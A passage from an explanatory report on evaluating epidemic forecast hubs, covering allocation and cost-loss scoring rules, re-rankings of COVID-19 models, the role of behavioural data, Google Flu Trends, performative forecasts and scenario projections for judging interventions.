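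- In Iceland, a university team's projections helped officials justify a rapid expansion of intensive care. In Madagascar, officials used daily forecasts to decide where to send ambulances. Both cases come from interviews in Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*.
- In Virginia, a dashboard compared projected COVID-19 admissions with the number of staffed beds in each region. *Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity and effective transmissibility*, which describes the model behind it, reports that it helped policymakers with allocation decisions.
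- In France, according to Nunes and colleagues, the authorities used regional forecasts when they moved hospital patients between regions and when they decided on lockdowns.

| Decision | Hub forecasts | Models built for one place |
|---|---|---|
| Public messages | Documented | Documented |
| Staff, beds and patient transfers | Proposed | Documented |
| Drug supplies | Proposed | Reported in interviews |
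| Closures and lockdowns | Proposed | Documented |

Distance between modellers and users probably explains part of the difference. The people Christen and colleagues interviewed trusted forecasts largely because they knew the modellers and because the forecasts fitted local conditions. In a 2024 report by the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, 43% of US states and territories said that models were not relevant to their jurisdiction or did not represent it.

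Surveys give mixed evidence on how often forecasts change decisions. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) surveyed 39 American public health practitioners in 2015. Only seven said that they or their colleagues had looked at Columbia University's influenza forecasts, and only two had used them in decisions. One said the forecasts had changed communication with the public and preparations at a healthcare facility. The survey did not ask the same question about FluSight.

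*Data generation and modeling during COVID-19* (Nixon, Truelove and Gardner, 2026) surveyed 112 people who had worked on the American response. More than half of those who used data and models said collaborating with researchers had directly affected their decisions. But only a third of the modellers and data collectors who had worked with such users heard whether their work had been useful. Both surveys recruited volunteers by mass email, so they probably overstate how much the average health department relies on models.

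### Sharing out 100 beds

Since records of real decisions are so scarce, some researchers test forecasts on invented ones. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, imagine an official who has a fixed supply of something, such as beds or ventilators, to divide among several places. The official follows the forecast completely, and the *allocation score* measures the result:

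1. Divide the supply so that the forecast's expected unmet need is as small as possible.
2. When the outcomes are known, add up the unmet need in all places.
3. Subtract the unmet need that would have remained with perfect foresight.

allocation score = sum of unmet need − max(0, total need − supply)

A score of 0 is the best possible, and a score of 10 means that ten patients who could have had a bed went without one.

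Suppose an official has 100 beds to divide between two states, and a team forecasts a mean need of 60 beds in state A and 40 in state B. Both forecasts are exponential distributions, so the chance that need exceeds x is e^(−x ÷ mean). The best division makes the chance of a shortage equal in both states. If the chance were 45% in A and 30% in B, moving one bed from B to A would, on average, serve 0.45 more patients in A and 0.30 fewer in B. The chances are equal with 60 beds in A and 40 in B, when each state has a 37% chance of running short.

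State A then needs 90 beds and state B needs 30. A is 30 beds short, while 10 of B's beds are empty. Total need is 120 beds, so 20 patients would go without one however the beds were divided. The score is 30 − 20 = 10.

The table adds three other forecasts for the same outcome. The last column shows the average CRPS, which the WIS approximates, for the two states. Lower is better for both scores.

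| Forecast means (A and B) | Beds (A and B) | Unmet need | Allocation score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 30 | 10 | 17.3 |
| 120 and 80 | 60 and 40 | 30 | 10 | 21.7 |
| 75 and 25 | 75 and 25 | 20 | 0 | 15.1 |
| 240 and 80 | 75 and 25 | 20 | 0 | 39.9 |

The second forecast predicts twice as much need as the first but leads to the same division and score, because with exponential forecasts only the ratio between the means affects the division. The fourth forecast is far too high in both states, and its CRPS is more than twice the first forecast's. But it has the right ratio, three to one, so an official who followed it would have left ten fewer patients without a bed than one who followed the first. Someone choosing between the two by CRPS or WIS would have picked the first, which was worse for this decision.

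The scores also depend on the number of beds available. With 10 beds instead of 100, all four forecasts would score 0 because every bed would be used whichever state it went to. They would also score 0 with 1,000 beds, because both states would have more than enough.

### Re-ranking the COVID-19 models

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to real forecasts from the original US COVID-19 hub. These were forecasts of daily hospital admissions 14 days ahead for the 50 states and Washington DC, made for 15 Mondays around the Omicron wave of winter 2021-22. They assumed a supply of 15,000 units, each enough for one new patient, which was too little at the peak and more than enough before and after. They also scored a division of the supply in proportion to each state's population, without using a forecast.

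On Monday 3 January 2022, hospitals admitted 19,581 patients, so at least 4,581 would have gone without. The allocation score and the WIS ranked the ten models that had forecast that day's admissions very differently. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS but the third-worst allocation score, 1,358. Its forecasts were close to the outcome in many states, but following them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select had the best allocation score, 669, but the fourth-best WIS. Its forecasts were generally too low, but they captured the differences between states better.

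Nine models submitted forecasts for all 13 weeks from 29 November to 21 February. The table shows their average scores, with the best WIS first.

| Model | WIS | Allocation score | Rank by allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 67 | 526 | 4 |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 70 | 389 | 1 |
| CU-select | 81 | 502 | 3 |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 87 | 483 | 2 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 93 | 594 | 5 |
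| JHUAPL-Gecko | 110 | 929 | 8 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 112 | 643 | 6 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 116 | 707 | 7 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 155 | 1,473 | 9 |
| *Division by population* | none | 464 | not ranked |

Over the whole three months, the same four models led on both scores, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.83, compared with about 0.3 for 3 January alone. In this wave, the WIS was therefore a reasonable guide to which models were good for this purpose over the full period, but a poor guide to which was best on 3 January.

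The hub's ensemble was the only entry that beat the rule of allocating by population, and its average advantage was 75 patients, or 0.5% of the supply. On 3 January the population rule did slightly better, scoring 865 against the ensemble's 873 (lower is better). In the published version of the paper, Gerding and colleagues note that differences in the score may be small compared with the supply, or with the errors made in carrying out a planned allocation.

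The test covers only one wave, and no official faced this decision. Teams submitted 23 quantiles without knowing about the allocation score, so the researchers had to estimate the rest of each distribution. They show that applying the score after the fact makes it improper. A hub could avoid this by announcing the score beforehand and asking teams to submit their allocations directly. The score also counts every unmet need equally, even if some states' populations are more vulnerable, and it assumes that the allocation doesn't affect how many people fall ill. That assumption is reasonable for ventilators but not for vaccines.

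### The case for a general score

A hub has many users, and its organisers don't know what decisions those users face. A forecast error has different consequences for stockpiling ventilators, planning a hospital rota and writing a radio announcement. The main argument for the WIS is that it doesn't depend on any one of these decisions.

The WIS can in fact be derived from a decision of its own. Suppose a hospital can buy as many beds as it likes for $1,000 each, and every patient without a bed costs it $10,000. An extra bed is worth buying as long as the chance that someone will need it is above 10%, so the hospital should buy up to the 90% quantile of its forecast. Each empty bed then wastes $1,000, and each missing bed costs $9,000 more than buying it would have. The quantile score at the 90% level has the same one-to-nine ratio of penalties. In general, if a unit costs C and each unmet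 need costs L, the right quantile is

probability level = 1 − C ÷ L

The WIS averages the scores of 23 quantiles, so it measures how well a forecast would have served 23 hospitals with different costs, each buying for itself. Dividing a fixed supply among states is a different kind of decision, so the two scores can disagree. Gerding and colleagues also point out that the WIS weights quantiles equally to approximate the CRPS, and that this weighting has no particular public health rationale.

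A forecast's value can vary greatly with the user's costs. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) considers a health department that must decide each autumn whether to pay for a vaccination campaign in case the season is severe. It should pay if the forecast probability of a severe season is above C ÷ L, where C is the cost of the campaign and L is the loss from a severe season without one. The *value score* is the share of the possible saving that the forecast achieves, measured against a department that relies on how often past seasons were severe (32% of the time). A perfect forecast scores 1, and a negative score means the department would have done better to ignore the forecast.

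The table applies this to CU-BMA, a Columbia University model, over seven seasons, of which only 2017-18 was severe. The model gave that season a 54.5% probability of being severe, another season 38.5%, and each of the others less than 10%. The table gives expenses as multiples of L.

| C ÷ L | Expense using past frequency | Expense using CU-BMA | Expense with perfect foresight | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
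| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |

The same seven forecasts are perfect for one department and useless for another whose campaign costs slightly more. Gerlee and colleagues found no clear relation between the models' value scores and their original ranking on FluSight's log score. But the data include only one severe season, so a model's value score depends heavily on a single forecast, and the finding is weak evidence that the log score picks the wrong models. It is stronger evidence that organisers can't choose one cost ratio for everyone.

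Another drawback of using the allocation score as a hub's only score is that it is proper but not strictly proper. As the bed example shows, a team with exponential forecasts could double every number without worsening its score. A hospital that used those forecasts to plan its staffing would then prepare for twice as many patients as the team expected. The WIS would penalise the doubling. *When are predictions useful?* proposes *weighted contextual interval scores*, which build the user's needs into the WIS, but these scores are improper, so a hub that ranked teams by them would again give teams a reason to hedge.

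Gerding and colleagues accept that no single score suits every user, and that some users, such as officials who want to keep the public informed, may be unable to put a number on their losses. They propose that hubs publish decision-based scores in addition to the WIS. This seems right, because most readers need forecasts with the right level, which the WIS rewards, and a department with a particular decision to make can do its own calculation from the hub's public archive. The hospital that buys up to the 90% quantile, for instance, can rank the models by their scores on that quantile alone.

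A department without the staff to do this can reasonably use the ensemble. *From metric to action* tested forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases for several kinds of decision-maker and found that ensembles often, but not always, gave the most value.

All these tests assume that officials do exactly what the forecast implies. In practice, officials also have their own data, advice from colleagues and political constraints, and may already make sensible decisions without a forecast. Gerding and colleagues suggest comparing a forecast's allocations with those that experts would choose without it, and trying out new scores in simulation exercises or pilot studies with health departments.

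## Deciding whether to include behavioural data

People change the course of an epidemic by reacting to it. Alessandro Vespignani, who models epidemics, contrasts this with the weather in an article by Northeastern University (2025): "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway." People who hear that admissions are rising may avoid crowds or wash their hands more often, which slows the spread of the virus. The hubs nevertheless collect almost no data on people's behaviour.

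### What the hubs leave out

FluSight and the COVID-19 hubs score forecasts of admissions, emergency visits, cases or deaths. They don't ask teams to forecast how many contacts people have, how much they travel or how many wear masks. The target closest to a behavioural measure is the share of emergency department visits due to the disease, which depends on who seeks care as well as on who is ill.

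Vaccine uptake would be the easiest behaviour to forecast in the same way, because health authorities already count doses, but it isn't a target either. CDC's *FluSight forecast hub* describes last season's round as collecting forecasts of admissions and emergency visits. Scenario projections use vaccination as an input. For example, NIH (2025) lists vaccine coverage and effectiveness among the data behind its influenza model.

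Forecasting teams may also use behavioural data as inputs. In December 2020, CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting* listed mobility data and estimates of the effect of social distancing and face coverings among the teams' sources. How a team can use such data depends on its model. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024*, which covers 105 models, found that mechanistic models were the most likely to include behaviour. Statistical models treated behaviour as an outside variable that might help predict the outcome.

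Hubs don't keep a standard record of what each model assumes about behaviour, although CDC tried to early in the pandemic. One of its first forecast pages described each model's assumptions. Columbia University, for instance, had three versions, in which people cut their contacts by 20%, 30% or 40%. A later page sorted the death forecasts into three groups. By 12 November 2020, CDC said there were three categories for the case forecasts but listed only two. Five entries assumed that the level of distancing would change, and 17 assumed existing measures would continue for the next four weeks.

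These lists show which teams expected a change, but not its size or direction. They also group statistical models that only extend the recent trend with mechanistic models that represent existing measures, because both counted as assuming that those measures would continue. CDC warned on the November page that the models' assumptions might not reflect recent changes in behaviour.

Today's hubs rely on the metadata file that each team submits. *Model metadata*, part of the hubverse documentation, recommends metadata fields that are likely to stay the same from round to round, and suggests describing anything that changes in a separate text for each round. The template has free-text fields for data sources and methods but none for assumptions about behaviour, so a team can mention mobility data or leave it out. The Flu Scenario Modeling Hub is stricter and requires teams to answer a list of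 questions about how they designed their models.

### Why hubs might leave it out

The hubs don't explain the omission in their rules, so all four reasons below are inferences about the organisers' motives. Researchers or the hubs have documented some of the facts behind these reasons.

- *Forecasts reach only a few weeks ahead.* This is a documented fact, since the last horizon is three weeks after the reference date. Behaviour has little time to change the outcome within that period.
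- *Recent admissions already reflect recent behaviour.* This is an inference. If people started avoiding crowds a month ago, the slower growth is already in the data.
- *Behaviour lacks a uniform weekly measure.* Researchers have documented the difficulty. *Data informed epidemiological-behavioural modelling* (2024) describes behavioural data as particularly hard to collect during epidemics and to interpret as a series over time. The number of contacts people report, for instance, depends on how the survey words the question.
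- *Several pandemic data series ended.* Google published mobility data during the pandemic and Facebook ran worldwide surveys, as Grieve, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of investing in data, models, experiments, team science*, recount. Both stopped in 2022.

The last reason can explain why few teams use mobility data now, but not the original choice of targets, because the first COVID-19 hub and FluSight's admissions forecasts both started while the data were still available.

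### Deaths with and without a reaction

An invented example shows how much the omission matters at different horizons. Suppose a disease kills 100 people this week and deaths grow by 30% a week if nobody changes their behaviour. In a second version, people become more careful as deaths rise:

next week's deaths = this week's deaths × 1.3 ÷ (1 + this week's deaths ÷ 2,000)

At 100 deaths, the divisor is 1.05 and growth is 24%. At 400 deaths, the divisor is 1.2 and growth is only 8%.

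| Weeks from now | Deaths if nobody reacts | Deaths if people react | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 124 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 286 | 218 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 440 | 3.13 |

After one week, the difference would fall within any reasonable prediction interval. After ten weeks, a forecaster who ignored the reaction would expect three times as many deaths as occur. In the second version, deaths level off at 600 a week, because the divisor is then 1.3 and cancels the growth.

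The comparison makes short-term forecasters look worse than they are, because they update their models every week. Suppose people do react, and a team makes its forecast in week 4, when deaths have just risen by 19%, from 183 to 218. The team knows nothing about behaviour and assumes this latest growth rate will continue. The table compares its forecast with that of a team that still uses the original growth rate of 30%.

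| Forecast week | Actual deaths | Forecast from 30% growth | Forecast from 19% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 256 | 284 | 260 |
| 8 | 372 | 623 | 439 |
| 14 | 532 | 3,007 | 1,252 |

Using the latest growth rate cuts the error from 11% to 2% one week ahead, and from 67% to 18% four weeks ahead. This is the best argument for leaving behavioural data out of a short forecast, because updating the growth rate corrects most of the error without them. Ten weeks ahead, the updated forecast is still more than twice as high as it should be.

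The argument is weaker when behaviour changes suddenly. The latest admissions can't reflect a holiday that began yesterday or a rule that the government will lift on Monday. Grieve and colleagues found in their review that when policy changed, models that drew partly on human judgement forecast better than models that relied only on epidemiological assumptions.

### What 61 COVID-19 models had in common

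In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) looked for features associated with accurate forecasts in the original US COVID-19 hub. They collected 490,210 point forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models, made between April 2020 and March 2021 for 57 places, one to 20 weeks ahead. They classified the models by hand and compared the errors of the different types for the same place, date and horizon, so that no model did better just because its forecasts were easier.

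Mechanistic models did worse than statistical models and ensembles at short horizons, but better beyond four or five weeks. The exception was a small group of mechanistic models that used *state resetting*, which on average beat all the other types at both short and long horizons. A simulation that runs from the start of an epidemic gradually drifts from reality, and state resetting corrects its current number of infected people to match the latest data before the forecast begins.

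Hubs now collect forecasts only up to about the horizon at which ordinary mechanistic models began to do better. Officials can therefore learn little from a ranking of four-week forecasts about which type of model to trust for the next four months.

These results show only an association. A team that resets its model may also be more skilled or spend more time on its forecasts. Accuracy also varied widely within each type.

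The evidence on behaviour in this part of the work is weaker still, because it came from reading descriptions of the more accurate mechanistic models instead of from the statistical comparison. Several of these models used data on government policies and mobility to explain past transmission, then made an assumption about the future, such as that current measures would continue. One of them, IHME-CurveFit, also switched on restrictions in its simulation whenever projected deaths passed eight per million people a day. Rahmandad and colleagues couldn't establish that any other model in the hub let the epidemic change people's behaviour in this way. They noted that the collection had "no standard way" to capture such responses.

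### Removing one feature at a time

The researchers then built a small model, SEIRb, to test the features directly. It divides each state's population into four groups: susceptible people, those infected but not yet infectious, infectious people, and those who have recovered or died. The transmission rate changes with the weather and with the risk of death that people perceive:

transmission rate = basic rate × weather effect ÷ (1 + α × perceived risk)^γ

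Perceived risk follows the recent death rate with a delay, which can differ between rising and falling deaths because people may take precautions faster than they drop them. The numbers α (alpha) and γ (gamma) set how strongly people react, and the researchers estimated them separately for each state and forecast date. When γ is 1, the formula has the same form as the one in the example above.

SEIRb forecast deaths in 53 places, up to 20 weeks ahead, starting from 46 dates. It did better than the median ensemble of the hub's models, ranking in the top ten at short horizons and second beyond five weeks. The researchers then removed one feature at a time and reran the forecasts.

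| Feature removed | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|
| People's reaction to deaths | Clearly worse than the median ensemble and most single models |
| State resetting | Worse at first, but little difference beyond eight weeks |
| Weather | Worse, especially at long horizons |

This is better evidence than the first part because the versions differ in only one respect. The reaction to deaths mattered most. Versions that kept it beat the median ensemble at longer horizons, even when one of the other features was removed.

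However, the version without a reaction was an unusually weak baseline. Its transmission rate changed only with the weather, so it could not produce the repeated waves of 2020. Teams in the hub could re-estimate transmission from recent data, like the team in the example that extends the latest growth. The test therefore shows that a simple mechanistic model needs some way to change its transmission rate, but not that adding a reaction would improve a good four-week model.

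The researchers built SEIRb after the events it forecasts and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped them. They scored only point forecasts, so the results don't show whether modelling behaviour gives better prediction intervals. The data end before the Delta variant, and SEIRb doesn't model vaccination. The states' epidemics also rose and fell together, so the thousands of forecasts are far from independent.

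The same feedback may explain why the hubs' baseline is hard to beat. People become more careful when deaths rise, which slows growth, and relax when deaths fall, which lets growth return. Rahmandad and colleagues argue that this pulls the epidemic towards a state in which each case causes about one more, so deaths change little from week to week. The baseline repeats the last number, so it roughly accounts for this behaviour.

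### The warning from Google Flu Trends

Web searches seemed to offer a way to follow an epidemic without waiting for doctors' reports. Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008. Its developers took about 50 million common search queries and compared each one's weekly share of all searches with CDC's figures for the share of doctor visits due to influenza-like illness. They kept the 45 that together fitted those figures best, and used their combined share of searches to estimate the current level of illness up to ten days before CDC's report.

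The first results matched CDC's data closely. Then the system missed the start of the 2009 pandemic, and from 2011 to 2013 it consistently overestimated influenza, at one point forecasting twice as many doctor visits as CDC recorded. Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015. The system's average error over its lifetime was 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for repeating the latest official figure.

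There are several likely causes. People search for "fever" when they have another illness or when influenza is in the news. Google also kept changing its search engine, which changed what people typed. And among 50 million queries, some will closely follow a few past influenza seasons by chance, or because they too are more common in winter.

Search data can still help as a supplement. Combining Google Flu Trends estimates with the CDC's slightly older figures gave better results than either source alone. When Google Flu Trends became famous, it had not been compared with a simple baseline, which hubs now do routinely.

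Shemetov and Weber report that, for the 2024-25 season, the Delphi team at Carnegie Mellon tried emergency visits, Google data on symptom searches, and measurements of virus in wastewater as extra inputs to its admissions forecasts. Emergency visits improved the score most and were the input the team used in its submitted forecasts. This fits with the problem Google Flu Trends had, since a visit to an emergency department is much better evidence of illness than a search.

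### Mobility data against simulated reactions

Mobility data measure how much people move around, which is closer to transmission. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compares using these data with simulating people's reactions. It uses three mechanistic models to forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths up to four weeks ahead during the first wave, in eight cities and the South African province of Gauteng. The table gives each model's median WIS relative to a baseline like the one the hubs use.

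| How behaviour enters the model | Median relative WIS | Forecasts better than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Google mobility data set the level of contacts, and the latest level continues | 0.67 | 60% |
| People join a more careful group as deaths rise, and may leave it again | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| A formula lowers transmission as recent and total deaths rise | 0.83 | 58% |

The model with a careful group did slightly better overall than the mobility model, which used real data on movement. The mobility model had the best median in six of the nine places, but its lead over the careful-group model was statistically significant in only three of those six. In Bogotá, the mobility model did significantly worse than the baseline.

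Mobility data have been disappointing for several reasons. The researchers had to assume how contacts depend on movement. In their formula, if visits to shops, workplaces and other places fell by 30%, contacts fell to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of normal. Two people who each go out 30% less might meet 49% as often, but nobody knows whether infectious contacts fall by the same amount. In Bogotá and Gauteng, movement dropped in early 2020 in response to the worldwide emergency, while local cases and deaths were still rising, so the mobility model put the turning point too early. A forecaster also has to guess future mobility, and usually assumes it will stay the same.

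This test doesn't settle whether hubs need behavioural data. All three models included behaviour, so the test didn't measure how much worse a similar model would do without that data. The baseline is also easy to beat during a steep wave. Gozzi and colleagues used the later, corrected death counts. They argue that this affected all three models alike, which is reasonable for ranking them, but it probably made all the scores better than they would have been in a live hub.

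Models can also give similar forecasts even when they represent behaviour differently. For Santiago de Chile, the mobility model estimated that one case would infect 4.2 others in a population where nobody was immune, while the two models with simulated reactions estimated 1.9 and 1.8. An accurate forecast of deaths is therefore weak evidence that a model represents people's behaviour correctly.

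Comparisons of separately built models also provide weak evidence for including behavioural inputs. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) evaluated seven models that covered many countries. Among those released in October 2020, the smallest median errors in total deaths 12 weeks ahead were 23.7% for SIKJalpha, which included mobility, and 24.6% for the model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which included mask use and government restrictions. The worst model's median error was 36.4%. But the models differed in many other ways, and the evaluators worked at IHME.

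There is less evidence on surveys. Gozzi and colleagues did not test models driven by survey answers. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) cites American survey data in which behaviour was strongly associated with changes in COVID-19 deaths and admissions. That association doesn't show that a survey would improve next week's forecast, because the admissions data may already contain the same information.

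### New models with built-in reactions

Pant and colleagues fitted four mechanistic models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and Washington DC from March to July 2020. One model had a constant transmission rate, and in the other three, transmission fell as deaths rose. Each of those three fitted better than the constant-rate model in at least 18 of the 20 places.

The constant model also underestimated how contagious the virus was at the start and overestimated how many people would eventually catch it. A model without behaviour can reproduce a falling wave only by running short of people to infect, so fitting it to the decline implies that a large share of the population has already had the disease. If cases fell because people were being careful, many of them could still catch the virus when they relax. *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread*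 (2025) describes this kind of failure in New York City, where a model without behaviour fitted the first wave reasonably well but missed the second.

A model that fits past data better doesn't necessarily forecast better, and few researchers check whether it does. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, cite a review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. Researchers fitted their models to observed data in 68% of the studies, but compared forecasts with what happened in only 25%.

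Hong and colleagues compared the errors of infection forecasts from two versions of a model, one that included compliance with social distancing and one that didn't. In the first version, each person gains or loses by keeping their distance, depending on how common the infection is and what others do. The share of people who comply rises when complying is beneficial, and transmission falls in proportion, so 40% compliance lowers transmission by 40%. The researchers estimated these incentives from 120 days of hospital data in four states during the first year of COVID-19, then made the forecasts.

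| State | Change in error, 60-day forecast | Change in error, 90-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | −34% | −50% |
| Arizona | −56% | −42% |
| California | −47% | −31% |
| Colorado | −5% | +6% |

In Colorado, the seasonal change in transmission was enough to produce the next wave, so including behaviour did not improve the forecast. In the other three states, the model without compliance predicted a rapid decline and missed the resurgence.

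The gains are large, but the comparison is unfair to the model without compliance, which took its transmission rate from earlier studies and could not adjust it to the state's own data. The new model had four fitted numbers. The table also has only one forecast date per state. The forecasts look two and three months ahead, much further than the hubs' forecasts, so the results are consistent with Rahmandad's finding that behaviour matters most in long forecasts. They give little evidence about forecasts for the next three weeks.

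A fixed formula for people's reactions can also go out of date. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* reports that sensitivity to the epidemic varied with total deaths, vaccination and signs of fatigue. In the example with 100 deaths, if people tire of precautions and the 2,000 in the formula becomes 4,000, deaths level off at 1,200 a week instead of 600. A model fitted to the first wave would still forecast 600, and the forecaster could not tell from its formula that people's reactions had changed.

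### What a hub could ask for

Making mobility or contacts a target would be costly, because organisers would first have to find a measure that arrives every week and means the same in every state. The gain for forecasts of up to three weeks is uncertain. Recording what the models assume would be much cheaper. Each team could choose one answer per round:

- the model extends recent trends and doesn't represent behaviour
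- current behaviour continues
- behaviour changes on a stated date, for example at a school holiday
- behaviour responds to the course of the epidemic

CDC's lists of 2020 nearly did this, but they merged the first two answers. With a separate record for each round, evaluators could compare the groups' scores around turning points without classifying dozens of models by hand, as Rahmandad and colleagues had to do from descriptions sometimes only a few lines long. The answers would depend on teams describing their models accurately, and a season's results would still show association, not cause.

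The case for collecting more is stronger in a new pandemic, because people change their behaviour much more than in an ordinary influenza season and officials ask about the coming months as well as the coming weeks. A hub that had already agreed on the four answers could start recording them in its first round.

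## Assessing an intervention

Officials who close schools or run a vaccination campaign want to know how many admissions the measure prevented. That number is the difference between the admissions that would have occurred without the measure, which epidemiologists call the *counterfactual*, and those that did occur. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so epidemiologists have to estimate it. Hub forecasts filed before the measure took effect are not estimates of the counterfactual, because teams try to predict what will actually happen, including the effects of any measures they expect.

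### Why the gap is not the effect

Suppose a team forecasts an average of 1,000 influenza admissions for a state in three weeks' time. The governor closes the schools the next day, and hospitals later report 700. The difference of 300 is not necessarily the number of admissions the closure prevented. The table shows one way it could have arisen. All the numbers are invented, and officials would see only the 1,000 and the 700.

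| Situation | Admissions |
|---|---|
| Team's forecast if schools stay open | 1,100 |
| Team's published forecast | 1,000 |
| Outcome with schools open and nobody more careful | 950 |
| Outcome with schools open and people more careful | 820 |
| Outcome with schools closed and people more careful | 700 |

The closure prevented 120 admissions, and people avoiding crowds after hearing about the outbreak prevented another 130. The remaining 50 admissions in the gap between the forecast and the observed count are forecast error. With schools open, the team would have forecast 1,100 admissions, which was 150 too high. But it put the chance of a closure at 40% and expected 850 admissions in that case, so it published 0.6 × 1,100 + 0.4 × 850 = 1,000. Allowing for a closure lowered the forecast by 100, so only 50 of the 150 excess admissions remained in the published figure.

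A forecasting team is right to allow for a possible closure, because a forecast is meant to cover everything that might happen. The original US COVID-19 hub explicitly asked for forecasts of this kind, but most models assumed one particular course of policy and behaviour. If forecasters don't state their assumptions, nobody can account for them later when comparing the forecast with what happened.

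The forecast's uncertainty is also a problem. If the team's 95% interval ran from 600 to 1,600, an outcome of 700 would be unsurprising even if the schools had stayed open. Some models also err consistently in one direction. Friedman and colleagues noted that transmission models tended to overestimate COVID-19 deaths, probably because people and governments react when an epidemic gets worse. Any measure judged against such a model would seem to work.

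*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) shows that several models' forecasts of German cases made on 19 October 2020 had correctly picked up the rise, but the curve then flattened. The researchers attribute the flattening to a partial lockdown combined with new testing rules, so some of the apparent improvement may have been a change in counting. In Austria that month, according to *Estimation of exogenous drivers to predict COVID-19 pandemic*, a model's forecast stayed close to the reported cases for two weeks, until a light lockdown began. The timing suggests that the lockdown had an effect, but people may have become more careful in the same weeks.

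The German and Polish study concentrated on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because new measures affect them less. This makes the forecasts fairer to score but less useful for assessing a measure. Admissions lag behind infections, so the most reliable forecasts end before a closure has had much effect on admissions.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A published forecast can also influence the behaviour it depends on. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting futile. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that comes true after people react to it.

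Suppose each extra 100 admissions in a forecast frightens people enough to prevent 50, so that

admissions = 1,200 − 0.5 × forecast

If people change their behavior in response to a forecast, a forecast of 1,200 hospital admissions could lead to only 600 and look badly wrong, while a forecast of 800 could lead to 800. A team could publish 800 if it knew how the public would react, but teams don't know this.

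When officials act only if a forecast passes a threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose they close schools only if the forecast exceeds 900, and that the state will have 1,000 admissions with schools open and 700 with schools closed. Any forecast above 900 leads to 700 admissions, and any other forecast leads to 1,000, so no single number can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) analyses a similar example with COVID-19 and social distancing. It proposes a conditional forecast, which here would be "1,000 if schools stay open, 700 if they close" and would be correct whatever officials decide.

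Conditional forecasts are harder to score because officials take only one of the two options. For example, a forecaster might be able to predict admissions accurately with schools closed but not with schools open. By exaggerating the figure for open schools, the forecaster can persuade officials to close them and then earn a good score on the easier forecast, while the exaggerated figure is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores cannot in general prevent this. One of their remedies adds the official's own gain or loss to the score, but a hub serves many officials whose gains and losses differ.

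Hub forecasts probably have little effect on the admissions and deaths they predict in an ordinary influenza season, since their best-documented use is in public messages. The effect could be much larger in a pandemic, when a frightening forecast may help bring about a lockdown. If the lockdown then prevented many of the predicted admissions and deaths, the teams that forecast them would score poorly.

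### Projecting pairs of scenarios

Past admissions alone aren't enough to predict the effect of an intervention. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) illustrates this with two simulated epidemics that have identical histories until one gets earlier vaccination and stricter mask rules. Admissions in that epidemic then peak later and at a lower level. A model that only extends the shared history would give both epidemics the same forecast.

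Modellers assess interventions with scenario projections, in which every team works from the same listed assumptions. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) compares the method to an experiment in which the scenarios are the treatments. The scenarios differ from one another in one or two chosen respects. Some are decisions, such as whether to recommend a vaccine, and others are uncertainties that nobody controls, such as the arrival of a new variant.

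The Flu Scenario Modeling Hub varied two uncertain factors in its scenarios for the 2022-23 season. According to Signature Science, a company whose website displays the hub's projections, the scenarios assumed vaccine effectiveness of 50% or 30% and prior immunity at the usual level or half of it. The table shows these scenarios with invented numbers of admissions for a season.

| | Typical immunity | Half the usual immunity |
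|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 50% effective | 300,000 | 480,000 |
| Vaccine 30% effective | 360,000 | 600,000 |

The better vaccine prevents 60,000 admissions if immunity is typical and 120,000 if it is low. Comparing the numbers within a column isolates the vaccine's effect, whereas comparing opposite corners of the table would mix it with the effect of immunity. *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* reports that in the hub's real projections, higher vaccine effectiveness and coverage went with substantially lower peaks and fewer admissions over the season.

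Teams can sharpen the comparison by pairing their simulation runs. They draw one set of uncertain values, such as how contagious the virus is, and run it under every scenario. Here are three invented runs for a school closure:

| Run | Schools open | Schools closed | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild epidemic | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Moderate epidemic | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Severe epidemic | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |

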